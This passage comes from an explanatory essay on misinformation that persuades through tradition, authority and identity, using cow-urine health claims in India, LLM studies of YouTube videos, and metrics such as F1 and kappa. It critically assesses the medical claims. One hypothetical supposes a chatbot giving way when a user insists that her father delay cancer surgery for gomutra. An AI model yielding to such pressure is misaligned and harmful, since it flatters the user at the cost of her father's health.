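# How large language models fail on misinformation that persuades through tradition, authority and identity

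## The cow-urine example and the jobs given to language models

Culturally embedded misinformation leads people to a false or unsupported belief mainly by appealing to heritage, respected figures or group belonging. One example is the promotion of cow urine, called gomutra in Hindi (also spelled gaumutra or gau mutra), as a medicine in India. Its promoters draw on scripture, the standing of the people who endorse it, and laboratory findings that are real but much narrower than the cures they advertise. Two papers, *When Cow Urine Cures Constipation on YouTube* (Khan, Kandala and colleagues, 2026) and *Dharma, Data and Deception* (Munir, Kandala and colleagues, 2026), used large language models, the AI systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, to analyse YouTube videos that promote or debunk the remedy.

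### A sacred substance and its advertised cures

Hindu tradition holds the cow sacred and treats its dung, urine and milk as purifying. Worshippers mix urine and dung with milk, curd and ghee (clarified butter) to make panchagavya, "five cow products", which is used in ritual and in Ayurveda, India's traditional system of medicine. According to *Gaumutra in perspective* (Gupta, 2026), a sympathetic newspaper essay, the classical Ayurvedic texts class cow urine among eight medicinal animal urines, and practitioners have traditionally prescribed it for ailments including digestive and skin disorders. They usually recommend it as a distillate called ark, and rarely raw. The pharmacologist Randhawa (2010), in *Cow urine distillate as bioenhancer*, adds that it is known in Ayurveda as "Sanjivani" and "Amrita", the names of a life-restoring herb and the nectar of immortality in Hindu myth.

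A person who drinks gomutra may be following a practice much older than the internet, and someone can use panchagavya in worship without believing that it treats diabetes. The health claims are a separate matter. One speaker in the videos that Khan and colleagues collected recommends drinking cow urine as "a permanent solution to constipation" that also treats obesity and detoxifies the liver, the kidneys and the rest of the body. Another recommends it for high cholesterol, fatty liver and low bone density, saying that it reduces phlegm and wind. A third tells viewers that a patent exists for making medicines for cancer and other diseases from cow urine, and shows the certificate on screen.

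Public bodies make similar claims. The national cow commission, the Rashtriya Kamdhenu Aayog, has claimed that cow milk, dung and urine can treat conditions including psoriasis, eczema, arthritis and leprosy, according to South First's *From kidney stones to pneumonia, cow urine can cause diseases* (2023). The state of Uttar Pradesh has planned cow-urine remedies for 19 diseases, including diabetes, heart disease and asthma, according to Asia News Network's *India's Uttar Pradesh promotes cow urine-based remedies for 19 diseases*.

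### The people who vouch for it

In September 2019 Ashwini Choubey, then India's minister of state for health, told an audience in Coimbatore that cow urine "is used even for the treatment of incurable disease like cancer". Firstpost reported that he also said the AYUSH ministry, which is responsible for traditional medicine, was seriously working on it. He cited the former prime minister Morarji Desai, who he said used to drink cow urine for its medicinal benefits (NDTV, 2019). Khan and colleagues argue that endorsements like Choubey's make claims without scientific support harder to counter by lending them institutional legitimacy.

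Pragya Thakur, a parliamentary candidate for the governing Bharatiya Janata Party (BJP), also promoted cow urine, saying it had cured her cancer. Her surgeon then confirmed that he had operated three times to remove the cancer, as The Free Press Journal pointed out in an editorial against the claim. In March 2020 a Hindu religious group, with the support of a member of parliament, held a 200-person event to promote cow urine as a cure for Covid-19. *The Religious Roots of Belief in Misinformation* (Chauchard and Badrinathan, 2025) cites the event as an example of medical misinformation that invokes religious identity.

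The argument was still going on in July 2026, when the opposition politician Priyanka Gandhi Vadra mocked V. Kamakoti, the director of the engineering institute IIT Madras, as a "gau mutra expert". Kamakoti had said that cow urine has anti-bacterial and anti-fungal properties, according to Hindustan Times' *'Gaumutra expert' vs 'top tech brain'* (2026). In reply, 215 academics signed an open letter, reproduced in The New Indian Express' *Academicians object to Priyanka Gandhi's 'gau mutra expert' dig* (2026), that listed his scientific credentials and objected that mockery cannot replace reasoned engagement. Alok Rai, who runs the management school IIM Calcutta, went further, telling a news agency that cow urine helps with skin diseases, immunity, digestion and weight control, according to Prokerala's *'IIT Madras Director Kamakoti's contributions should not be questioned'*. Both men have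 real standing, though not in medicine; Kamakoti's field is computer science.

### The medical evidence

Some research on the medical use of cow urine exists. *Medical Usefulness of Cow Urine* (2008), a health minister's written answer to India's lower house, the Lok Sabha, describes laboratory experiments at CIMAP, a research institute in Lucknow. A very low concentration of cow urine distillate made the antibiotics rifampicin and ampicillin more active against bacteria, and the distillate also made the cancer drug paclitaxel more active. The distillate came from a centre in Nagpur that sells it in bottles.

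Work of this kind led to the patents that promoters cite. A later ministerial answer, the Lok Sabha's *Development of Cow Urine as a Medicine* (2015), counts four American patents since 2002. The best known, *Pharmaceutical composition containing cow urine distillate and an antibiotic*, covers the distillate as a booster for other drugs. Down To Earth's *Liquid asset* explained at the time that it may make the pills people take more potent. Two details in the patent text conflict with the way people use it in argument. The inventors found the boosting effect only at tiny concentrations, and it disappeared at higher doses. They also reported similar activity in distilled urine from buffalo, camels and deer. Patent examiners judge whether an invention is new and useful enough to protect, which is a much lower bar than showing in patients that a treatment works.

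Scientists at one institution, the Indian Veterinary Research Institute, have produced evidence that each side can use. *Bacterial profile and comparative antimicrobial efficacy of fresh urine* (Singh, Agri and colleagues, 2022) compared the urine of cows, buffaloes and humans. It found at least 14 types of harmful bacteria in samples from cows and bulls, and buffalo urine killed bacteria better than cow urine did. According to The Wire, Singh concluded that nobody can generalise that cow urine is antibacterial. R.S. Chauhan, a former director of the institute, objected that the study had tested fresh urine, when the recommended product is the distillate. His objection is fair as far as contamination is concerned, but it doesn't support his further claim that the distillate helps against cancer and Covid. The Tribune reported that concentrated extracts studied by another team at the institute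 killed *E. coli*, *Salmonella* and other bacteria in the laboratory. Many substances, including bleach, can do this, but most are useless as medicines.

There is little evidence from human patients that cow urine treats the 19 diseases on the list. *Zootherapeutic uses of animals excreta*, a paper on the medicinal use of elephant dung and urine in Laos, briefly reviews the cow-urine research: test-tube studies, several experiments on rats (on wound healing and blood sugar, for instance) and one clinical study in humans, in which an oral extract relieved haemorrhoids. CION Cancer Clinics states that no trial recognised by the main American and European oncology bodies has shown cow urine or panchagavya to treat cancer in humans. CION is a weak source, because a private clinic has an interest in where patients go. But the politician Meenakashi Lekhi, who defends cow urine in *Gau Mutra* (2026),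 cites the patents and antibacterial studies and also grants that the findings overall come mainly from laboratories and animals.

### What a language model is

A large language model is an AI system that interprets and produces text. Its builders start with an enormous collection of writing, much of it from the web, and a network containing billions of adjustable numbers. The network repeatedly predicts the next word, or part of a word, in this text, and a training program adjusts the numbers slightly each time to make the right continuation more likely. The network also learns facts this way, because good predictions about a sentence on Indian rivers depend on facts about those rivers. The builders then train the network further, on examples of good answers and on people's ratings of its replies, until it responds usefully to questions and instructions.

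A model trained only to predict text learns to reproduce what people commonly write, whether or not it is true. Khan and colleagues point out that health misinformation in the training text can therefore resurface in a model's output. They add that nothing corrects it, which is too strong, because later training is partly meant to do so. The mix of sources also matters. If most of the training passages on gomutra were English-language news reports, a model would learn a lot about the political row but very little about how a family in Gujarat talks about gomutra at home. Many chatbots now also search the web before they answer, which helps with recent facts, but the web has gaps of its own.

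### Four jobs that can fail separately

Suppose someone gives a language model a transcript of the video in which the speaker has a patent certificate, and asks whether the claim is true. The literal claim is fairly close to the truth, since patents on cow urine distillate do exist and the 2002 one mentions anticancer drugs. The implied claim, meaning what an ordinary viewer takes from the video beyond its literal words, is that cow urine treats cancer. A model can assess the literal claim correctly without addressing the implied one.

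A researcher might instead ask a model to identify the appeals in the transcript, meaning recognisable ways of winning agreement. Munir and colleagues gave their models definitions of 14 appeals. Holding up a patent certificate fits their "appeal to authority", which covers invoking experts, institutions or leaders to validate a claim. That label would be just as correct if the drug worked, since an oncologist who cites a regulator's approval is also appealing to authority. A model could therefore label every appeal correctly without determining whether the message is true.

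Platform moderators are instead concerned with the video's stance, meaning whether it promotes the remedy or debunks it. A doctor who makes counter-speech, content that argues against misinformation, may play the patent clip in full and then spend five minutes explaining why a patent isn't a clinical trial. The doctor's video then shares much of its wording with the original. If a model mistakes the doctor's video for promotion, the platform may remove the correction.

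People also ask chatbots directly. A woman whose father has a tumour might ask if he can try gomutra for a few months before surgery. Her family has always trusted it, and she has seen the certificate. A model might have all the facts about the patent and still give way when she insists. It could also hold firm so contemptuously that she closes the window. One person Chauchard and Badrinathan interviewed explained her belief in a piece of medical misinformation by saying, "Our Hindu religion teaches us that it is the right thing to do". A list of laboratory findings doesn't address this religious reason. The stakes are higher than in the other jobs because a few months' delay can make a treatable cancer untreatable.

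### How researchers score the answers

When a job has an agreed right answer, researchers count how often the model's output matches human judgements. In a hypothetical example, a person and a model each sort the same 100 videos by stance.

| | Model: promotes | Model: debunks | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Person: promotes | 72 | 8 | 80 |
| Person: debunks | 12 | 8 | 20 |
| Total | 84 | 16 | 100 |

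The model missed 8 promoting videos by classifying them as debunking, which leaves their misinformation unmarked. It also wrongly flagged 12 debunking videos as promotion.

Precision is the share of the model's flags that are correct. It flagged 84 videos as promoting and was right about 72, so precision is 72/84, or about 0.86. Recall is the share of the real cases that it caught, here 72 of 80, or 0.90. Either figure is easy to push up by sacrificing the other (flag one blatant video and precision is perfect), so researchers often report F1, which combines them and drops sharply if either is low:

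F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

With these numbers F1 is high, at about 0.88, even though the model got 12 of the 20 debunking videos wrong. A program that flagged every video regardless of its content would score slightly higher, with a precision of 0.80, a recall of 1 and an F1 of 0.89.

Cohen's kappa is harder to fool in this way. It measures how far two judges agree beyond what chance would produce:

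kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

The person and the model agree on 72 + 8 = 80 videos, so observed agreement is 0.80. Chance agreement is how often they would agree if each assigned labels at random but at their usual rates. Both would answer "promotes" 0.84 × 0.80 = 0.672 of the time and "debunks" 0.16 × 0.20 = 0.032 of the time, for a total of 0.704. Kappa is then (0.80 − 0.704)/(1 − 0.704) = 0.096/0.296, or about 0.32. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, 0 means agreement no better than chance, and a negative value means less agreement than expected by chance. On a commonly used scale, 0.21 to 0.40 is "fair". The program that flags everything gets exactly 0.

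The same arithmetic works for labelling, with labels or terms in place of whole videos. But if people check only the labels a model assigned, they can estimate its precision but not its recall, because nobody has counted the appeals it missed. Munir and colleagues acknowledge this limit in their own check. Answers to a worried daughter fit the table least well, since there is no single correct reply to compare them with. Researchers have to write down what a good answer would contain and ask people to grade the replies against it. Kappa then measures how well the graders agree.

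## When a message misleads without being plainly false

Culturally embedded misinformation meets three conditions. It must be a message, so a bottle of distillate on a shop shelf doesn't count. It must lead some people to believe something that is false or that nobody has good evidence for. And it must persuade mainly through heritage, respected figures or group belonging, so a false claim that people believe because of a faked graph is a different kind of misinformation.

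The definition does not require a message to be literally true. Khan and colleagues describe their subject as misinformation that is "not straightforwardly false but persuades through cultural authority". That description fits the patent certificate well but fits much of their other material badly. "A permanent solution to constipation", for example, is an ordinary medical claim without good evidence. The Daily Dot found an influencer with close to 695,000 YouTube subscribers who recommended a weekly dose of distilled cow urine to pregnant women to ensure a healthy child.

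The tags that Munir and colleagues collected support this. Six models marked the appeals in each transcript: four from OpenAI (GPT-4, 4o, 4.1 and 5), Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, and Mistral Medium 3. In promoting videos, the models tagged 0.655 efficacy appeals per 100 words (statements that an action prevents or fixes a problem), compared with 0.394 appeals to tradition or religion. Promoters, then, most often say that the remedy works. "Not outright false" is a matter of degree, because a video of a few minutes can go from scripture to a true statement about a patent to a false one about cancer.

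### Half-truths, lies, beliefs and untested remedies

A half-truth, such as the patent claim, is a true statement that misleads because of what the speaker leaves out. Some half-truths make no appeal to culture, as when a car dealer mentions a car's new engine but not its bad brakes, so half-truths and cultural appeals only partly overlap.

In the US National Academies' *Understanding and Addressing Misinformation About Science* (2025), an expert committee defines disinformation as misinformation that people circulate knowing it is false. A trader who knows his bottles do nothing and a believer who drinks from them every morning might post identical videos, which would misinform viewers equally. The committee left intent out of its definition of misinformation because intent belongs to the person who shares a message, and is very hard to establish once many people have shared it. *Information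 Hazards as Activity and Content*, a philosophy paper, also separates the content of misinformation from the intention behind it.

Some philosophers use "disinformation" more broadly. Simion (2023), in *Knowledge and Disinformation*, applies it to any content that tends to produce ignorance, whether or not anyone intends it to. In Simion's example, a trusted village journalist who is too easily impressed by scientific disagreement reports on local television that scientists disagree about the safety of vaccines. This is true in that a few isolated scientists do dissent, and the journalist doesn't mean to mislead anyone, but the villagers start to doubt what experts tell them. In the National Academies' terms, this would be misinformation at most, and the rest of this discussion follows that usage.

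The belief that the cow is sacred is religious, and no clinical trial bears on it. Using panchagavya in worship is a customary practice, not a message, although a person can turn it into one by recommending panchagavya to the sick. Someone who says "Nobody has tested this properly, but my family uses it" is describing an untested remedy accurately. Presenting the same remedy as established is misleading, because it makes the audience more confident than anyone has reason to be.

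### The argument for calling it misinformation

If the literal words of a message are true, it isn't obvious that "misinformation" is the right name for it. The argument that it is goes like this:

1. An ordinary audience predictably takes the message to imply a certain claim.
2. That claim is false or unsupported.
3. The message is what leads the audience to believe it.

If all three hold, the message has misinformed people, and pointing to its literal words is no defence.

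People routinely take more from a sentence than it states. In *Logical Soundness Is Not a Reliable Criterion for Neurosymbolic Fact-Checking with LLMs*, Chan, Gaizauskas and Zhao (2026) give the example "John had a fight with Marilyn and decided to break up with her". Readers conclude that the fight came first, and often that it contributed to the decision. If John had decided a week before the fight, the sentence would be true but misleading. Chan and colleagues are concerned that software that checks whether a claim follows logically from verified facts would let such sentences through.

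The patent certificate is a less certain example of a misleading message than the John and Marilyn case. The inference about John depends on a use of "and" that English speakers share. Inferring that a remedy works because it has a patent depends on a belief about what patent offices do, and a patent lawyer watching the video wouldn't make that inference. Calling the remedy Sanjivani, after the life-restoring herb, suggests something only to people who know the myth. The National Academies committee notes that the same information can inform one person and mislead another. It therefore asks for evidence that a message actually misleads people, rather than a researcher's judgement that it would.

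The committee's example is a Washington Post headline that vaccinated people now made up a majority of Covid deaths. The headline was true, because the overwhelming majority of the most vulnerable people had taken the vaccine. Anti-vaccine groups recirculated it rapidly, and the committee takes this as a sign that they understood it to mean that the vaccines didn't work. This is fairly weak evidence, because it shows how committed opponents thought they could use the headline, and ordinary readers may have understood it differently. There is even less evidence of how viewers understood the claims about cow urine, because Khan's and Munir's teams analysed transcripts and did not ask viewers. A cheap study could show one group the patent clip and a comparison group something else, then ask both what cow urine can treat.

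The second premise is better supported, at least for serious diseases, because there is so little human evidence that cow urine treats cancer or diabetes. But an unsupported claim isn't necessarily false. The National Academies' definition covers claims "inconsistent with the weight of accepted scientific evidence at the time", and a claim that nobody has tested isn't obviously inconsistent with any evidence. Such a claim can still be treated as false under a convention about medicines, which the committee describes as a presumption that a new drug doesn't work, and may be risky, until evidence shows otherwise. That rule is meant to protect patients, and it doesn't show that a given remedy is useless. A careful critic would therefore say "there is no good evidence that cow urine treats cancer" rather than "science has proved that it can't".

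Critics of misinformation research attack the third premise most directly. The philosopher Daniel Williams, in *Misinformation is the symptom, not the disease*, argues that misinformation is often a symptom of a deeper public malaise, in which case debunking and censorship will help less than people hope. For example, someone who grew up in a household that used gomutra, and who distrusts hospitals, may look for the video because she already believes in the practice. Weatherall and O'Connor, in *Fake News!*, add that models of rational polarisation make misinformation harder to define. In these models, people can reason sensibly from different starting points and still end up further apart, so a false belief doesn't by itself show that somebody's message was at fault.

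According to The Irish Times' *Awareness of your own biases is the best defence against misinformation* (2025), Williams said that misleading bias and selective communication "can be really damaging", though he also described an "intense panic" about misinformation inside establishment institutions. A message can also do harm by building on a belief people already hold. For example, a family that has always taken gomutra for indigestion already trusts it, so they may believe a video that says it treats tumours.

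The word "mainly" is also hard to justify. To know that a video persuades mainly through its appeal to heritage, a researcher would have to compare how two versions of it affect viewers, one with the scripture and the saintly names and one with only the medical claims. Neither cow-urine study made this comparison, and counting tags can't replace it, because one mention of a revered teacher might persuade viewers more than ten mentions of the liver.

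### True headlines on Facebook

The best evidence that true statements can mislead on a large scale comes from American news about Covid vaccines. In *Quantifying the impact of misinformation and vaccine-skeptical content on Facebook*, Allen, Watts and Rand (2024) estimated how far stories shared on Facebook had lowered Americans' intention to get vaccinated. They treated a story's impact as how much it changes the mind of a person who sees it, multiplied by the number of people who see it.

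The researchers first ran randomised experiments with 18,725 participants in total. They showed people headlines from 130 vaccine stories, some from mainstream outlets and some known to be false, and measured the effect on their intentions. A separate group rated the headlines for qualities such as plausibility and political leaning. According to MIT Sloan's *Misleading COVID-19 headlines from mainstream sources did more harm on Facebook* (2024), one quality, how strongly a headline suggested that the vaccine harms people's health, reliably predicted the effect. The researchers then used crowd ratings and language-processing software to predict the effect of 13,206 vaccine-related links that had circulated widely between January and March 2021. They used Facebook's data to find how many people had viewed each link.

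False stories about the COVID vaccine were more persuasive when people saw them, but they drew far fewer views than sceptical stories that fact-checkers had not flagged. CIDRAP's *Truthful yet misleading Facebook posts drove COVID vaccine reluctance* reports that, in experiments, false claims about the vaccine lowered the intention to take it by 1.5 percentage points. Links flagged as misinformation drew 8.7 million of the 2.7 billion views, or 0.3%, while unflagged sceptical stories drew hundreds of millions. The unflagged stories lowered the intention to vaccinate by an estimated 2.28 percentage points per US Facebook user, compared with 0.05 points for the flagged ones, a 46-fold difference.

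The published effect of 0.05 points is small because the material fact-checkers had flagged, though very persuasive, reached only a small share of American users. Facebook had about 233 million users in the US, so 8.7 million views is about 0.037 views per user. At 1.5 points per view, that gives roughly 0.056 points, close to the published figure.

The most-viewed link was a Chicago Tribune story whose headline began "A healthy doctor died two weeks after getting a COVID vaccine" and added that health officials were investigating. It had 54.9 million views, more than six times as many as all the flagged links together. According to the article, the cause of death was uncertain, but most people who scroll past a headline never open the article. The three-premise argument applies here, with stronger evidence than in the cow urine case. The headline implied that the vaccine killed him, the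 implication was unsupported, and randomised experiments found that headlines of this type change what people intend to do.

The figures concern intentions to vaccinate, not actual vaccinations, and Allen calls the researchers' estimate that as many as 3 million more Americans could have taken the vaccine "back-of-the-envelope". The effects of most of the 13,206 links were predicted from tests of a much smaller set of headlines. The data leave out videos and photos that people posted directly. Websites with low credibility ratings received 5.1% of the views, far more than the flagged links did, so fact-checkers probably left some plain falsehoods unflagged.

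The study's larger limit for understanding culturally embedded misinformation is its subject matter. It covered American news, and the doctor's story makes no appeal to scripture, a revered figure or a community. The study shows how much effect misleading truths can have, but not whether cultural appeals work. Its method would still apply to them, and views of the cow-urine videos are similarly lopsided. The average video in Munir and colleagues' collection had 564,111 views, while the median had 39,320, and a few popular videos account for most of the audience. The tag counts aren't weighted by views, so they can't show whether those few rely on scripture or on claims about the liver.

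### Objections to the word

The most common complaint about the term "misinformation" is that people apply it to anything they dislike. *Misleading Panic over Misinformation*, from the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank in Washington, says that people commonly use it for claims that are "not objectively false but subjectively considered misleading". Researchers partly concede this. The National Academies cite a review of health research that found 75 different definitions of misinformation and related terms. In *How Do You Solve a Problem Like Misinformation?*, published in Issues in Science and Technology, a member of the National Academies committee says that everyday use of the term ranges from outright falsehoods to incomplete information that could be skewed.

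Simion's account shows how far the stretching can go. On that account a signal r is disinformation for an audience, about a true proposition p, whenever

P(p | r) < P(p)

where P is the probability of p on the evidence available to that audience. Let p be "surgery gives this man a better chance than gomutra". Suppose his daughter's evidence supports p at 0.95, and the certificate on the screen lowers that to 0.80. Then the video has disinformed her, even if every word in it is true and she books the surgery anyway.

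The same formula applies to Simion's example of someone who truthfully says that it is raining. A listener who knows that Mary dislikes rain now has less reason to think that Mary is out for a walk. If Mary is in fact out walking, the remark counts as disinformation. Simion replies that this is strictly correct, and that the accusation would sound absurd only because nobody was discussing Mary. This explains why the accusation sounds odd but does not narrow the concept.

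A better reply is to narrow the term, as the National Academies do when they ask for evidence that a message misleads people. The videos that promise a cure for constipation qualify at once under that standard because they assert the claim outright, but the patent video is only a strong candidate until somebody surveys its viewers. That drawback seems worth accepting, because a label that experts could attach to any truth they disliked would deserve the Cato Institute's complaint. Even the narrower term has unclear boundaries. Doctors call anticoagulants "blood thinners", which is factually wrong, and the National Academies committee accepts that only social convention makes this a helpful simplification.

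Another objection is that if a message can be misinformation without being false, officials who decide what counts can use the word against opinions they want to suppress. The National Academies committee acknowledges that consensus partly reflects power, that scientific bodies have their own biases, and that some of these bodies once promoted claims of inherited racial superiority.

Officials can also mislead. Nautilus' *Vaccine Hesitancy in an Era of Misinformation* reports that in November 2025 the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention changed its guidance to call "vaccines do not cause autism" "not an evidence-based claim", on the grounds that studies have not ruled out the possibility that they do. Taken literally, this reason is hard to fault, because studies can almost never rule out a possibility completely, but a worried parent will take it to mean that vaccines may well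 cause autism. The National Academies' committee had used "vaccines cause autism" as its standard example of a false claim. In India, a health minister and the national cow commission have both promoted cow urine, and it is hard to imagine a government label applying to them.

Evidence rather than official rank should determine what counts as misinformation, but somebody still has to interpret the evidence. A researcher can call a video misinformation without asking YouTube to take it down. Deciding whether to remove it means weighing the harm against free expression. Penn Engineering's *Reexamining Misinformation* (2024) quotes Allen and colleagues, who call this "an extremely challenging normative question with no straightforward solution". Allen suggests letting users do some of the fact-checking, but that may work less well for claims about a remedy that many of them grew up with.

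The strongest objection in the Indian case is that the label "misinformation" treats biomedicine as the only kind of knowledge. The National Academies' committee warns against using the label to hide differences in values or identity, and its example comes from within Western medicine. Some experts want breast-cancer screening to start at 40 and others at 50. Each camp has accused the other in peer-reviewed journals, one alleging misinformation and the other unethical recommendations, although the data support either choice. Those who favor 40 care more about catching every case, while those who favor 50 care more about avoiding needless treatment and saving scarce resources.

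Some claims about gomutra are like this, but claims that it cures disease aren't. One speaker in Khan and colleagues' videos recommends cow urine for high cholesterol on the grounds that it reduces phlegm and wind. Those are Ayurvedic categories that a laboratory has no obvious way to measure, but a blood test can measure cholesterol regardless of what the patient believes. The speaker has therefore made a claim that biomedicine can check. Promoters who cite patents and antibacterial studies have accepted that standard themselves. The reply covers only claims of this sort. If a practitioner says that gomutra restores the body's balance and promises nothing about any disease, a critic has much less to test and should probably leave the claim alone.

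### Three hard cases

"Cow urine purifies" can be a religious statement or a medical one. *Through the Prism of Culture* (2025), a study of how well language models understand Indian traditions, explains that Hindus regard the products of the cow as pure and that priests often use cow dung for ritual cleansing. In one of its scenarios, a priest spreads dung on the walls of a room before a ceremony and sends volunteers to fetch cow urine for another ritual. If he tells them that the urine purifies, he is talking about ritual purity, and this isn't misinformation. A speaker in Khan and colleagues' collection makes a medical claim, that drinking cow urine "purifies the blood" and detoxifies the liver. A case in between would be a priest who offers a cup of it to a man with hepatitis and says only that it will purify him. The man may well think he is being offered a treatment. Whether this is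 misinformation depends on what he and people like him would understand, which can't be determined from a transcript alone.

Suppose a grandmother tells her grandson that she drank gomutra (cow urine) every morning for years and her stomach trouble went away, so he should try it for his. She is sincere, and her account of her own stomach may be perfectly accurate. But she implies that the urine cured her and will help him, which is unsupported, and he believes it largely because of who she is. Her advice fits the definition of misinformation, though most people will find the word too harsh because it sounds like an accusation. It needn't be one, since, as Simion points out, a person can do any bad deed blamelessly, including misleading someone. *Durably Reducing Belief in Women's Health Misinformation Through Culturally Adaptive AI Videos* (2026) applies this idea in its Hindi scripts, which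 present each false belief as something people say and never as something the listener is foolish to believe. The National Academies also suggest that researchers concentrate on misinformation that is more likely to cause harm, which would leave out most grandmothers' advice.

The last case is a remedy that turns out to work. If a good trial in 2035 showed that cow urine distillate relieves constipation, a video that recommended it years earlier would have been right, at least about relief. The video's claim would still have been misinformation when it was made, because the National Academies' definition depends on the evidence available "at the time". The speaker didn't know that the remedy worked, and viewers who trusted the video were lucky. The trial would support the same claim from 2035 onwards, but the claims about cancer would remain unsupported.

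The phrase could also cover claims that turn out to be true. Early in the Covid pandemic, the consensus was that the virus spread through contact with surfaces, and it later shifted to spread through the air. A scientist who insisted on airborne spread in the first weeks was contradicting the consensus, but she was right. If she had good data, it seems wrong to put her in the same category as the man with the patent certificate. The committee's wording leaves some room for her because it refers to the weight of the evidence rather than a vote among experts, but few people can tell the two apart in a fast-moving emergency. Anyone who applies the label should at least record the date and the evidence so that somebody can remove it later.

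## How tradition, authority and identity persuade people

A grandmother might tell her grandson to try gomutra (cow urine) because the family has always used it. People often have good reason to listen to arguments like this, because most of what anyone knows about food and illness came from somebody older or better informed, and nobody has time to test it all.

The philosopher Douglas Walton studied everyday arguments like this one, which fall short of proof. He sorted them into argumentation schemes, common patterns of reasoning that each have premises, a conclusion and "critical questions" for the listener to ask. *Using Argument Schemes As A Method Of Informal Logic* (2010) quotes his view that a person who accepts the premises has a good reason to accept the conclusion, but shouldn't do so uncritically. A bad answer to one of the questions can be enough to defeat the argument. The textbook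 chapter *Argument Schemes and Argument Mining* lists 28 schemes, including arguments from popular opinion and from expert opinion, and a 2008 compendium by Walton and two colleagues has 96.

### Tradition

In Walton's style, an appeal to tradition looks like this:

1. People in this community have done this for generations.
2. If it didn't work, they would probably have given it up.
3. So it probably works.

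The second premise is usually the weak point. A listener should ask whether people would have noticed if the practice failed, and whether they might have kept it for another reason. It also matters whether they used it for the same purpose, and what happened when anyone tested it.

Suppose a village's fishermen have always moored their boats in one cove during storms. If the cove gave poor shelter, they would have lost boats and gone elsewhere, so a newcomer does well to follow them without waiting for a survey of the seabed.

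The same argument fails for cow urine and cancer, because tumours often grow slowly, many patients also receive other treatment, and those who die can't report that the remedy failed. Pragya Thakur credited cow urine with curing her cancer, although a surgeon had operated on her three times. Even for indigestion the argument is weaker than it seems, since most stomach upsets pass on their own. Hindus also had a religious reason to keep using panchagavya, whatever it did for their digestion, so its survival is weak evidence of its medical value.

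The appeal to tradition fails most clearly with Covid, because nobody can have a centuries-old tradition of treating a disease that first appeared in 2019. People who promoted cow urine as a treatment extended a tradition of using it for other ailments. *Religious Messaging Against Covid-19 Misinformation*, an early draft of the paper Badrinathan and Chauchard published in 2025, quotes someone who attended the cow-urine event in New Delhi in March 2020: "We have never felt the need to consume English medicine". The speaker appeals to both a long-standing practice and a shared identity.

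A tradition can persuade people even if it is newer or less local than they think. The German physician Samuel Hahnemann founded homeopathy in the 1790s, and it reached India in the nineteenth century. Many Indians now consider it part of their own heritage, and it is the H in the AYUSH ministry's name. Even Chauchard and Badrinathan describe it as having "roots in traditional Hindu culture", which is historically wrong but shows how thoroughly India has adopted it. About 65% of the people they surveyed believed that homeopathy can cure Covid.

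If heritage is part of the reason for that belief, it must be perceived heritage, since homeopathy is originally German. But survey respondents weren't asked why they believed it. Government backing or a good experience with a local homeopath could explain their answer just as well. Researchers could easily test the role of heritage by telling half of a sample about Hahnemann, homeopathy's German founder, before asking the question.

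### Authority

The scheme for expert opinion is the one that argumentation theorists have studied most closely:

1. This person is an expert in a certain field.
2. She says that a claim in that field is true.
3. So the claim is probably true.

Walton lists six questions for testing an argument from expert opinion. Is the person cited a credible expert? Does the claim belong to her field? Did she say this, or something close to it? Is she honest and unbiased? Do other experts agree with her? Does she have evidence?

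An oncologist who has examined a man's tumour and tells his daughter that he needs surgery soon will usually pass all six tests. V. Kamakoti, the computer scientist who runs IIT Madras, passes the first but fails the second when he talks about the antibacterial properties of cow urine. The patent certificate fails the third when a promoter cites it as proof of a cancer cure, because the examiners never made that claim.

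Lists of fallacies often include the appeal to authority, and Walton agrees that it can be one, especially when an expert is cited inappropriately. He connects such errors with heuristics, or mental shortcuts. A listener goes straight from "an expert says so" to "it's true" without asking the questions that would test the appeal. The shortcut saves a lot of time and is usually harmless, which is why someone posing as an expert can exploit it.

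Traditional authority is different. It comes from custom, religion or age, and nobody has tested it against results. It still has a sound use, which fits another of the schemes in the textbook list, the argument from position to know:

1. This person is in a position to know about a certain matter.
2. He says that something about it is true.
3. So it is probably true.

Someone's authority supports a claim only if they are in a position to know whether it is true. A priest can know which substances a ritual requires, and a grandmother can know how her family prepared gomutra. But preparing gomutra for decades teaches her almost nothing about whether it shrinks tumours.

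One speaker can claim both religious and scientific authority. For example, an Ayurvedic physician in saffron robes might open a video with a Sanskrit verse, mention his doctorate and then recommend cow urine for cancer. A devout viewer may trust him because of the robes and take the doctorate as confirmation. He can cite scripture to a critic who asks for a clinical trial, and laboratory science to one who doubts scripture. But the claim about cancer needs medical expertise, which the robes and the verse don't provide. A fair way to test his case is to imagine him making it in a suit and without the Sanskrit, which wouldn't weaken it if the medical evidence were good.

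Armand, Augsburg and colleagues (2024), in *Religious proximity and misinformation*, found that residents of slums in Lucknow and Kanpur, the two largest cities of Uttar Pradesh, trusted doctors more than religious leaders for information about Covid. On a scale from 0 to 1, average trust was 0.85 for doctors, 0.73 for the government and 0.53 for religious leaders, even though 64% of residents agreed that their faith strongly affected their daily life and important decisions. Covid was a new disease, and people might answer differently about a remedy they grew up with. Still, the finding may help explain why someone selling a sacred substance would also show a patent.

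### Identity

An appeal to identity is the hardest of these arguments to write down, because the speaker rarely spells it out:

1. You are one of us.
2. People like us believe this.
3. So you should believe it too.

Belonging to a group is sometimes relevant to whether a claim is true. If most of a woman's relatives can't digest milk, she has reason to be careful with it, since relatives share genes. During the pandemic, many Indians heard a similar claim, that the Indian immune system is resilient to Covid, but nobody had shown that being Indian protected them. It therefore helps to ask whether the group shares anything relevant to the claim.

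How much weight a group's belief deserves also depends on whether its members made up their minds independently. If a thousand people copied a belief from each other, their agreement deserves little more weight than the first person's word. One participant told Chauchard and Badrinathan about forwarding messages to a Hindu religious group on WhatsApp, sometimes without being sure they were true, to avoid being the only one who shared nothing. The participant picked messages that seemed likely to be popular, and added that "if many people like it, I come to know it is true". If other members do the same, the likes reflect only what members expected each other to like.

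This participant also describes a fear of standing out, which gives a person a reason to say something whether or not she has a reason to believe it. Another interviewee, the woman who said her religion taught her that a medical practice was right, added that this was what being part of Hindu history and culture meant to her, and that she wanted to pass it down to her children. Tradition and identity are hard to separate in her answer. If a doctor tells her that the practice doesn't work, she may hear him asking her to be a worse Hindu and a worse mother, even if he only means to correct a mistake about medicine.

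### How often false claims use these appeals

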